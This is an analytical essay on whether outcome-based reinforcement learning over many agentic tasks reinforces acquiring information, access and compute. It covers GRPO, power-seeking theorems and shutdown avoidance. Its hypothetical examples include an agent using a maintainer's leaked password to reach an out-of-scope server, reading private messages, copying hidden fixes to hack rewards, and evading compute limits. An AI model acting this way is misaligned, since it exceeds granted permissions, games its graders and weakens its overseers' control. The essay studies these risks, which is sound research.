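# Does outcome-based training on many agentic tasks reward gathering information, access and compute?

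## How models are trained on outcomes across many tasks

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a grader scores the final result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Since 2024, developers of large language models have applied this method first to math and programming problems, then to long tasks in which the model searches the web, runs commands and edits files. Finding information, gaining access to systems and obtaining more computing power help with many of these tasks, whatever their subject. AI safety researchers ask whether training on outcomes strengthens a general tendency to take such actions, and whether the model will then keep taking them when the task doesn't need them or the user hasn't allowed them.

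Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in that it generates varied behavior and keeps what scores well. The similarity matters partly because people often attribute human acquisitiveness to natural selection rather than to intelligence. On this view, ancestors who secured food, territory and allies left more descendants, and a mind without that history need not want the same things. This is reassuring about AI only if nothing in a model's training selects in a similar way.

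### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek says in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained the smaller of two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but doesn't consistently carry out requests.

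Supervised fine-tuning supplies that tendency. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of worked examples of the behavior the developer wants. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a model from NVIDIA, engineers used more than 7 million examples, many of which record other AI models reading files, calling tools and operating a command line. For one part of this data, they simulated 16 customer-service conversations per scenario, had a judge model assess them, and kept successful ones. A finished model that carefully gathers information before it acts may have learned the habit from these examples, before reinforcement learning began, and filtering for success may have influenced which examples it saw, so it is harder to attribute the behavior to reward.

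In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, without a worked example, and receives a numerical reward for each. When developers first applied the method to chatbots, the reward usually came from a second model that estimated which answer human raters would prefer. A verifiable reward comes instead from a rule or program that checks the answer. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gives the two standard cases: in mathematics, the checker tests whether two expressions are equivalent, and in programming, it runs the code against tests.

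An outcome reward scores the final result of an attempt, whatever steps led to it. Process supervision scores the steps, whether or not the result also counts. "Verifiable" refers to how the score is produced rather than what is scored, so a program that checked each step would give a verifiable reward that is not an outcome reward. In practice, a reward that is one is usually also the other.

### One coding task, from prompt to weight update

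Suppose a user reports on the code-hosting site GitHub that a date library returns the wrong weekday for years before 1900, and the maintainers later fix it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek turned such reports and fixes into training tasks. Its engineers mined millions of pairs of fault reports and code changes, and kept those with a reasonable description, a correct fix and tests to check it. An automated agent then installed the software that each project needed. The engineers accepted the resulting setup only if the correct fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before.

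An environment is the software setting for a task, including its tools, files, network and grader. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the term slightly differently, as the possible states, the possible actions and the rules that connect them. It treats the goal, starting point and reward as part of the task. Under either definition, one environment can contain many tasks, so developers' counts of environments and tasks can differ.

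In the setup that NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* describes, each attempt opens a container, which is an isolated copy of the project's files. The prompt contains the fault report. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one that lists the files. A program called a harness runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. In the date example, it might search for the weekday function, read it, write a short script that reproduces the error, change two lines and run the existing tests. This is an agentic task because it takes many actions with tools, and each action depends on the results of earlier ones.

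When the model finishes or reaches its turn limit, the harness extracts the changed code and runs the ground-truth tests. Developers normally hide these tests from the model. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, also describes hidden tests for programming-contest problems. The reward is 1 if the code passes and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt, including all its reasoning, commands and outputs, is called a rollout. A successful rollout earns the same reward whether the model worked out the fix itself or found the maintainers' fix left in a folder.

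A single reward of 1 or 0 is weak evidence of how well the model did, because the task may have been easy. Most of the developers discussed here therefore use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the reward for each attempt, or rollout, with the group's average. It then changes the weights to make everything the model wrote in the better rollouts more probable and everything it wrote in the worse ones less probable, whether or not a particular step helped. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, reports that the update ignores text returned by tools and that engineers discard rollouts that failed because the container crashed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its newest model on agentic tasks in batches of 64, with 16 rollouts per task (1,024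 in total) and up to two hours for each rollout.

If all 16 rollouts pass, or all fail, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore filter out such tasks. NVIDIA removed prompts that the fine-tuned *Nemotron 3 Super* already answered correctly every time, and DeepSeek dropped artificial tasks that its model never solved in a hundred tries. The remaining tasks are ones the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In these tasks, one more fact or permission plausibly decides the result, though neither company measured this.

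The reward also seldom depends on the outcome alone. DeepSeek's combines the result with a penalty for length and a term for keeping to one language. A length penalty reduces the reward for longer reasoning, so it directly discourages using more computation, one of the behaviors at issue here.

### From single answers to many environments

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The reinforcement learning publicized with these models dealt mostly with questions that have one checkable answer, such as the result of a calculation or a program that passes its tests. The model wrote one long response to each question, with little to gain from looking anything up and no outside computer system to access.

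This had changed by the end of 2025. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) states that an increasing diversity of tasks and environments now defined reinforcement learning at the frontier. The overview paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), reports a switch from training on different tasks in separate stages to training on all of them at once. The compute used for post-training, the work that follows pretraining, also rose. DeepSeek put it at more than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. The published counts are below.

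| Report | Published | Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | About 85,000 agentic tasks: 50,275 search, 24,667 code repair, 5,908 code interpreter, 4,417 general. The general tasks sit in 1,827 artificial environments |
| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Over 10,000 scenarios from software faults and terminal work, with search tasks besides |
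| *Nemotron 3 Super* | April 2026 | 21 environments and 37 datasets, including mathematics, safety and chat |
| *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* | June 2026 | More than 150 simulated domains for tool use, besides code and search |

These numbers are not directly comparable because environments differ in scope. One of NVIDIA's 21 environments can cover a whole field such as competition mathematics, while DeepSeek's artificial environments hold fewer than three tasks each on average. A model trained on 1,827 of DeepSeek's environments has therefore not necessarily seen more variety than one trained on NVIDIA's 21. Raw totals can also overstate the number of usable environments. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) started with a public pool of 14,399 command-line environments and kept about 3,500 after removing those that a judge model found defective and those that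 a capable agent could not solve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, gives 1.2 million rollouts for *Nemotron 3 Super*. That would be roughly 290 updates at the 4,096 rollouts per update that NVIDIA reports for its main stage.

Search tasks, in which the assignment is to find information, make up 59 percent of the DeepSeek list. The company's example of a general task asks for a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant and a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. It comes with 15 tools, of which 14 look things up and one submits the answer. If a model looks things up more readily after this training, it has learned what its developers set out to teach, so the change is not an unexpected effect of rewarding results. None of the categories in the list has obtaining access or computing power as its purpose.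 If training makes a model more likely to seek either of them, it does so because they helped the model complete tasks that had other purposes.

Developers also differ in how they combine training on many tasks in one model. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* on its 21 environments simultaneously, because training on one at a time severely reduced performance on other benchmarks. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a single stage covered tasks from terminal use and office work to search, safety and chat, with several harnesses so that the model would not overfit to one. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on reasoning, agentic work and general conversation in separate, successive stages. DeepSeek used a mixed stage for V3.2 but dropped it for V4. It now trains a specialist for each domain by reinforcement learning, then trains one student model to match the specialists on text that the student produces.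 For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA combined the two approaches by training broadly first, then training specialists and merging what they had learned into one model. This choice matters to the argument below because rewards from different tasks can directly reinforce each other only where they act on the same weights.

Not all agentic tasks carry an outcome reward either. For search, terminal use and conversational tool use, NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* partly with PivotRL, a form of process supervision that picks out single turns from an expert's record and rewards the model for acting much as the expert did. Only the software-repair stage ran whole rollouts against a pass-or-fail test. Half a year later, NVIDIA trained the agentic specialist behind Nemotron 3.5 Super on complete terminal, software and search tasks throughout, with no single-step environments. This line of models, at least,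 has moved toward outcome-based training. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek has a model grade the attempts against written criteria.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually publish such figures for their leading models. Their system cards mainly describe what the finished model can do and how it behaved in tests, and generally omit the number of training environments, the mix of tasks and the design of the graders. DeepSeek's engineers said open models lagged behind closed ones in late 2025 partly because they were trained with too little compute after pretraining. If they were right, the closed laboratories used more compute at that stage than was used for any model in the table, and possibly more tasks. Outsiders cannot check this, so most detailed evidence about training comes from open models, and the strongest models have to be studied mostly through their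 behavior after training.

### The argument in four premises

The idea that different goals call for similar means is called instrumental convergence, and it predates language models. Alparslan and colleagues state it as a conditional thesis that certain intermediate states, such as having resources or avoiding interruption, make success easier, so a capable, goal-directed system will find them useful under some conditions. They also note philosophical objections, including that agents with different goals often need different intermediate steps. The version examined here requires only a training process that rewards attempts in which resources happened to help. The model does not have to reason its way to the value of resources.

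1. Some moves help with most tasks. Call an action a generic instrumental move if it raises the chance of success on a large share of tasks, whatever their particular goals. This is a claim about tasks and environments, and one can examine it without training a model.
2. Outcome reward strengthens whatever raised success. If rollouts that contain the move beat their group's average more often than rollouts that lack it, the update makes the move more probable. Where the model never tries the move, or makes it every time, there is nothing to compare.
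3. These gains add up across varied tasks. Lessons peculiar to one task should partly cancel against those of another, while a move that helps everywhere gets a push in the same direction each time. The premise fails if the model learns the move separately for each kind of task, or if enough tasks penalize it.
4. What is learned extends beyond what a task needs or allows. The model searches when it already has the answer, or obtains access outside its scope, meaning the means and places that the task-giver has permitted, expressly or by plain implication.

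Most of the worry rests on the fourth premise, and ordinary transfer is easy to mistake for evidence of it. Transfer is the degree to which a change learned on one task alters behavior on another. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained five add-ons to NVIDIA's model, each on a different set of tasks. On tasks that the tool-use version newly solved, it more often found the data and the rules before acting. The version trained on documents, without any tools for operating other software, still gained 8 points on an office automation benchmark, where it more often read the spreadsheets. Information gathering spread to new work there, but that work required it. Evidence for the fourth premise would be a model gathering information or access that its task doesn't require. In the date example, the model would read the maintainers' private messages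 after it had already found the faulty line, or use a password left in the repository to reach a server nobody mentioned.

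## Which moves help with most tasks

Whether a move helps with most tasks depends on the mix of tasks. Looking things up rarely helps an agent solve an integral, but it is all that the search tasks require, and those make up more than half of DeepSeek's agentic list. A developer can therefore change which moves help with most tasks by changing the mix. To test a move on a given mix, one could have the same agent attempt each task with the move available and again with it blocked, then compare the success rates.

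### What counts as a generic move

The definition of a generic instrumental move depends on the chance of success, so it needs a baseline. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, makes the general point that arguments for instrumental convergence require an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the date library, reading the weekday function raises the chance of a correct fix compared with guessing, but it does little for a model whose prompt already quotes the faulty line.

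Generic moves are easy to confuse with task-specific steps, abilities and reward hacking. Changing the faulty line is a task-specific step, because it helps with only one task. Arithmetic helps with many tasks, but it is an ability the model brings to every rollout and can't get more of partway through. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the task was meant to require. It can involve a generic move, as when a model finds the hidden tests and writes code that passes only those, but a model that simply prints the output it expects the tests to check for is reward hacking without one.

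A generic move is also different from a goal the model plans for. A model may list the files in a folder because it reasoned that the list would be useful, or because successful rollouts usually began that way. The command has the same effect in both cases, and premise 1 concerns only the effect.

The moves considered here gain the agent information, access or compute. Information is any fact the agent did not already have. Access is the ability to read, change or operate something that was previously closed to it. Compute is processing, in the form of longer reasoning, more running time, more machines or more copies of the model. Gaining one often leads to gaining another. A password may open a server, the server may hold useful files, and extra machines can search those files faster. Other moves also fit the definition, such as backing up a file before editing it.

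### Inside and outside the task's scope

A useful move may still be out of scope. The table therefore sorts the moves for the date library by whether the task-giver allowed them and whether they raised the chance of success.

| | Within scope, helps | Outside scope, helps | Does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reading the weekday function | Opening the maintainers' private messages to learn which line they suspect | Opening those messages after finding the faulty line |
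| Access | Using the test account that the prompt supplies | Using a maintainer's own password to reach a server with better error logs | Creating an administrator account that no later step uses |
| Compute | Running the tests on all the container's processors | Running them on another team's machines to beat the time limit | Reserving machines and leaving them idle |

Moves in the last column can be inside or outside scope. For example, reading every file in the project after the fix works breaks no rule, but the task doesn't need it. An acquisitive habit, meaning a tendency to gain information, access or compute even when the task doesn't need it, would show up mainly in this column. Moves in the middle column are weaker evidence of such a habit, because an agent without it would also make them to finish the task.

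Some common moves are hard to classify. A code repository normally keeps a history of every past change, which programmers read to find out when a fault appeared. The history comes with the project, so reading it is within scope unless the task-giver forbids it. If a developer builds a training task from an old fault report and forgets to delete the later changes, the history also contains the maintainers' fix. Copying that fix serves a user well if they want the library to work, but it is reward hacking if the developer meant the task to require working out the fix. The model was allowed to read the history in either case, so the objection is to how it earned the reward.

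Thinking longer uses compute, but the developer usually sets a limit, and reasoning within that limit takes nothing from anyone else. Longer reasoning belongs in the first column when it improves the answer and in the last when it doesn't. It falls outside scope only if the model gets around the limit, for instance by editing the file that sets it or starting a second copy of itself to continue the reasoning.

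A credential, such as a password or access key, is the hardest of these cases because finding one in a file doesn't give an agent permission to use it. Suppose the project's test settings contain a password for a test database. The request implies permission to use it, because the user asked for a fix that passes the tests, the tests need the database, and the maintainers put the password there for that purpose. Trying the same password on the company's live database is out of scope. So is using a maintainer's personal key from a log file, even if it opens the same test database, because the maintainer didn't put it there for others to use. Permission depends on who issued the credential and for what purpose, which an agent can't always tell. An instruction to do "whatever it takes" doesn't necessarily give permission either, since the person giving it may have no authority over the server.

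None of this bears on premise 1 directly, because a move can raise the chance of success equally well with permission or without it.

### Why information usually helps

The best general support for premise 1 concerns information. Suppose an agent has to choose which of two files to repair, and only one contains the fault. If it guesses, it succeeds half the time. If it first runs a quick check that points to the right file 60 percent of the time, it can follow the check and succeed 60 percent of the time.

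If the agent starts out 90 percent sure of the first file, the same check is worthless. A result that points to the second file lowers its confidence in the first only to about 86 percent, so the agent repairs the first file either way and still succeeds 90 percent of the time. Information has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Having the information doesn't lower the expected payoff, because the agent can always ignore it.

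Tamuz (2026) gives the general argument in the lecture notes *The Value and Cost of Information*. Let p be the agent's belief that the fault is in the second file, and let v(p) be the best expected payoff it can get with that belief. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in p. Since v is the highest of those lines at every point, it is convex, or bowl-shaped. The check replaces p with a new belief q, which may be higher or lower but averages out to p. Because v is convex, the average of v(q) is at least v(p), so an agent that checks first does at least as well on average as one that doesn't.

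In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved the stronger result that one source of information is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first. Having no information is the extreme case of noise, so any free source is at least as good as none. The result holds for every payoff function, which closely matches the phrase "whatever their particular goals" in the definition of a generic move.

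It assumes, however, that gathering information uses no resources. Tamuz shows that when an agent has finitely many actions and one is best in each state of the world, its chance of choosing wrongly falls exponentially with the number of independent observations. Economists have traditionally assumed that each observation uses about the same amount of resources. Together these imply that, after some point, another observation improves the choice too little to justify the resources it uses. A coding agent uses turns and running time to gather information, and it loses reward if the developer applies a length penalty.

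Philosophers disagree about whether cost is the only exception. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* sets out the received view that every apparent case for refusing free information involves a hidden cost of learning. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information if it isn't certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. That exception plausibly matters for language models, since a model that may believe an outdated code comment could do better without reading it.

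The result also concerns a single decision-maker, and ignorance can be an advantage when other agents respond to what someone knows or will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes Sia, an agent who wants only paperclips and faces a predictor that is never wrong. The predictor has given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one over, and nothing otherwise. If Sia learns the prediction first, she has no reason to hand over the paperclip, so the predictor will have foreseen her refusal and given her nothing. She can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. On one standard theory of sequential choice, she should do so, because she then hands over the one paperclip and ends up with 9 instead of 0. Routine coding involves nothing this contrived, but a maintainer who catches an agent reading private messages may close its account, which leaves the agent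 worse off for having looked.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The formal support for access and compute comes mostly from theorems about power. In a simple example, an agent starts at a fork. Left leads to outcome A, where it stays. Right leads to a hub, from which it can go on to B, C or D and stay there. The hub resembles an access right that does nothing by itself but makes several outcomes reachable.

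Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a position as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and each goal is a reward function R that assigns a number to every state. In their notation,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the total reward that the best policy collects starting from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting there, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of the hub is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

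Power in this sense depends on which goals one averages over, so Turner and colleagues define "most goals" without choosing a particular distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to different states. Four different rewards can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. A gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the outcomes behind the hub gets it in the other 18, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up does best by going right in those 18. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, if the larger set contains a relabeled copy of the smaller and the layout meets some further conditions. Since shutdown is usually a single outcome with no way out, an agent does better by avoiding it under most reward functions.

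These results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Trained models meet neither condition. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which means roughly that changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings might be a reward function or any other input to how the agent decides. If every setting that leads to A has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the hub's outcomes instead, then settings that favor the hub outnumber those that favor A by at least n to 1. In the example, n is 3 because one can swap A's reward with that of B, C or D, so the hub's share of settings is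 at least n/(n + 1), or 75 percent.

The retargetability condition is very broad. Turner and Tadepalli point out that an agent choosing its final outcome at random satisfies it, since more outcomes lie behind the hub. Such an agent "tends to seek power" only in the sense that a random choice is more likely to fall in the larger set of outcomes. An agent that always goes left, whatever its settings, does not satisfy the condition. Retargetability is a property of the process that produces the agent, and the tendency is a count over the different agents that process could produce, not over the different tasks one agent might receive.

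Turner now criticizes how people use the earlier results. His post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* extended the n-to-1 reasoning to the real world, arguing that survival leaves trillions of possibilities open and that nearly all reward functions would favor it. In a note he added in May 2023, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. Reward usually supplies the updates that change the network. He considers the work on retargetability more realistic on this point.

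### From all possible goals to trained agents

Training also rules out many goals, so the goals a trained agent might have are not a random sample of all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar, then at DeepMind, tried to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that makes the agent's behavior in training the best available. They illustrate this with the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit what the agent did. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

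Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and others lead to further states. Training never reached any of these states, so swapping their rewards doesn't change how well a goal fits the training record. If a compatible goal favors shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to gives another compatible goal, under which shutdown is no longer best. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, or at least 90 percent when there are nine.

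They list six simplifying assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal during training
- the goal is a random pick from the compatible set
- states and actions are finite in number
- rewards are never negative
- later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones
- no state from training is reachable from the new one

The assumption that the goal is picked at random is the least plausible one for language models, because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably make some goals far more likely than others. The last assumption fits coding agents poorly, because an agent working on a new repository sees much the same files, commands and error messages as in training. The theorem is also about shutdown, so applying it to a password or an extra server would require showing that getting one lets the agent reach many more states worth returning to, which is plausible in some environments and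 false in others.

### Where different goals favor different means

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats information, money and compute as forms of power. An agent gains power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Free information can't narrow that range, because the agent can ignore it. All-purpose resources may widen it in every direction. If they do, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose to have them. Tarsney regards this case as a considerable idealization, since nearly every real choice rules out something.

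When neither option includes everything the other offers, which one is better can depend on the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Consider an example with four outcomes, adapted from the proof. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should rule out the fourth, because it is then certain to be content, whereas the other option gives it at most a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one of the four should choose the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Similarly, a programmer who must above all avoid breaking a running system needs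 backups and a way to undo changes, while one looking for a single faulty line needs search tools and logs.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behavior best for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome at will. A coding agent in a container with a turn limit is far from having such power.

Gallow goes further, arguing that even if resources would help with a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom, the philosopher who gave instrumental convergence its usual statement, makes that inference. Gallow says being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failing. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible also has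 no reason to acquire advanced technology, because doing so would delay the milk.

Gallow also asks which choices a perfectly rational agent would make if its desires were chosen at random. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. In a sequence of choices, it is more likely to take the step that allows more choices later, so Gallow would agree that most such agents go right at the fork. He also finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, toward keeping its current desires. He finds no general bias toward resources, technology or self-improvement. The bias toward later choices does not always favor safety, since an agent may prefer a game of Russian roulette that offers another choice each time it survives to a safe option that ends the game.

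His point applies directly to agentic tasks, because every action uses up turns. An extra server might be useful in most of these tasks, but finding one and logging in takes turns that the agent could use to work on the fix. A move's effect on success therefore has to account for the turns it takes. By that measure, reading a relevant file will help in most coding and search tasks, because it takes few turns and the agent seldom knows enough at the start. Seeking new access will help only where the environment restricts access to something useful, and seeking more compute only where time or processing limits the result.

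Developers know what their training tasks require, so we don't need to settle the question with Gallow's argument or the theorems, which are both about unknown goals. DeepSeek's travel-planning task came with 14 tools for looking things up, which is better evidence that information helps with that task than any count of possible reward functions.

### From most tasks to every task

Suppose a developer trains one agent on tasks that start at the fork, and each task names A, B, C or D at random. Going right is the correct first step for B, C and D, which make up 75 percent of tasks. An agent that always goes right and reads the task only at the hub succeeds 75 percent of the time. An agent that reads the task at the start goes left for A and right for the others, and succeeds every time. The second agent has no reason to visit the hub when the task names A, so the fact that a move is useful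 for most tasks does not by itself mean that an agent will make it on every task.

The 75 percent also depends on how often the developer asks for each outcome. If A is the goal in 70 percent of the tasks, going left is the better first step for an agent that can't read the task, even though the hub leads to three outcomes and the left path to only one. The power-seeking theorems count outcomes as if each were equally likely to be the goal, but training uses the tasks the developer has written.

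Two changes to the example make going right more attractive. If the agent learns which outcome it needs only after its first step, going right is the better choice because it leaves a 75 percent chance that the required outcome is still within reach. If a path leads back from the hub to A, an agent that always goes right can complete every task, though it takes a longer route when the task requires A. Coding tasks resemble both variations. The agent knows at the start that the user wants correct weekdays, but not which file contains the fault, and opening a file it turns out not to need rarely prevents the fix. The agent gets the same reward of 1 for passing the tests whether or not it opens the extra file, as long as it stays within the turn limit and the developer has set no penalty for length.

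## How an outcome reward strengthens the moves that led to it

Whether training makes a model open unneeded files more often depends on how the algorithm assigns credit to each action in a rollout. Mathematically, the update strengthens whatever tends to accompany success, which is slightly broader than Premise 2's claim that it strengthens whatever raised success.

### One score for the whole rollout

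Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move the weights in the direction

average over rollouts of (R − b) × [∇ log π(token 1) + ∇ log π(token 2) + …].

R is the rollout's reward, and π is the probability the model assigned to the token based on everything before it. Each ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b, usually a typical reward, from R so that below-average rollouts make the tokens the model wrote less likely. Bay and Yearick explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) that subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction.

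GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ:

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

A is the advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than the average rollout on the same task. Every token the model wrote in that rollout gets the same A.

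A command that printed the user's permissions during a successful repair of the date library is therefore reinforced as strongly as the edit that fixed the fault, even if nothing later depended on the command's output. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that giving every step the same credit makes the updates noisy. The problem gets worse as rollouts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a code-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout, all of which would share one advantage. Developers can divide the credit more finely by scoring individual steps.

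### Eight attempts at the same repair

Suppose the model attempts the date-library repair eight times. In four attempts it first lists the files, tools and services it can reach, and in the other four it starts editing immediately.

| | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Probes first | 3 | 1 |
| Edits immediately | 1 | 3 |

Half the attempts succeed, so the average reward is 1/2. The standard deviation is also 1/2, which gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure an advantage of −1. Probing appears in three successes and one failure, so its advantages add up to +2, while those for editing immediately add up to −2. The model becomes more likely to probe at the start of this task, although the developer never wrote a reward for probing.

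These totals are for rollouts of equal length. The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a probe in a rollout twice as long gets half the push.

A useless action can get the same +2 by luck. If four of the eight rollouts print the user's permissions, and doing so has no effect on success, the action will still net +2 or more in about a quarter of such groups. It will net −2 or less equally often, so these gains and losses tend to cancel over many groups. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this randomness to genetic drift, the chance variation in how common a gene is in a small population.

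### Covariance with success

After averaging, the remaining term is the covariance between the move and success, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were unrelated. In the example, 3/8 of rollouts both probe and succeed. If probing and success were unrelated, the expected share would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the covariance is 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8.

The same number comes from multiplying the move's frequency by its lead over the average. Let p be the share of rollouts that contain the move, f their success rate and F the success rate of all rollouts. Then p × (f − F) = 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/2) = 1/8. Evolutionary game theorists use this expression in the replicator equation, which describes how a type's share of a population changes:

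rate of change of p = p × (f − F).

At least in simple cases, the comparison between reinforcement learning and natural selection has an exact mathematical form. In the replicator equation, a type that does better than average spreads, and one that does worse declines. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derived the connection between this equation and the natural policy gradient, a version of the reinforcement learning update that corrects for how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent follows a "warped" version of the equation.

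The difference matters most for rare moves. In the two-option model that Rad and colleagues analyze, GRPO's rate of change contains the factor p(1 − p) twice, and the replicator equation contains it once. For the same gap in average advantage, a move found in 1 percent of rollouts would grow more slowly than one found in half of them, by a factor of about 25 under the replicator equation and about 640 under GRPO. These figures are for separate options. In a neural network the options share weights, so practice at a common move may also strengthen a rare one that resembles it.

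A move can covary with success without having caused it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with the Price equation, another result from evolutionary biology. For any trait measurable from a model's output, an update changes the trait's average level by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplied each output's probability. They tested a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined an action's chance of reward, and the trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

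GRPO removes some of these coincidences because it compares attempts at the same task. It doesn't strengthen a move just because the move is more common on easy tasks. But if the model usually prints the permissions in the same careful rollouts in which it reproduces the error, GRPO will strengthen both moves, even though printing the permissions is useless.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model, with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right, then tested the model on 512 questions with only wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. For models trained with suggestions that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or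 with no suggestions, the effect stayed near zero.

With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess, so following it probably raised success in training, although the paper presents this as a trait the reward did not target. The experiment is fairly direct evidence for premise 2, because the outcome reward strengthened reliance on a useful source of information, and the model kept relying on that source when it was always wrong. The task was very different from an agentic one, because each answer was a single letter and the model had nothing to acquire.

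The Price equation can't forecast any of this because it uses the probabilities after the update. A forecast needs a theory of the update itself, and the evidence for such theories is weaker. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a related prediction, that a covariance between token probabilities and advantages governs how quickly a model's outputs lose variety. The correlations in actual training were generally small, possibly because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than developers use. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model. The features that initially correlated with reward generally moved in the expected direction, but by varying amounts. Covariance with success therefore seems to predict whether a move will become more or less common better than it predicts the size of the change.

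It is also hard to tell from ordinary training records whether a move contributed to the outcome. Zhang shows that one can measure an action's contribution without bias by restoring the exact state before it, substituting another action, and letting the same model continue after each. Text logs may not even show whether the action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent checks a server exactly when some unlogged condition holds, and succeeds every time. Its logs could be the same whether the check usually helps or usually hurts.

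### When only one attempt succeeds

Suppose the tests need a data file that the developer forgot to include in the container. The model fails in seven attempts. In the eighth, it finds a maintainer's personal password in a log, uses it to reach a server outside the task's scope, copies the file and passes the tests.

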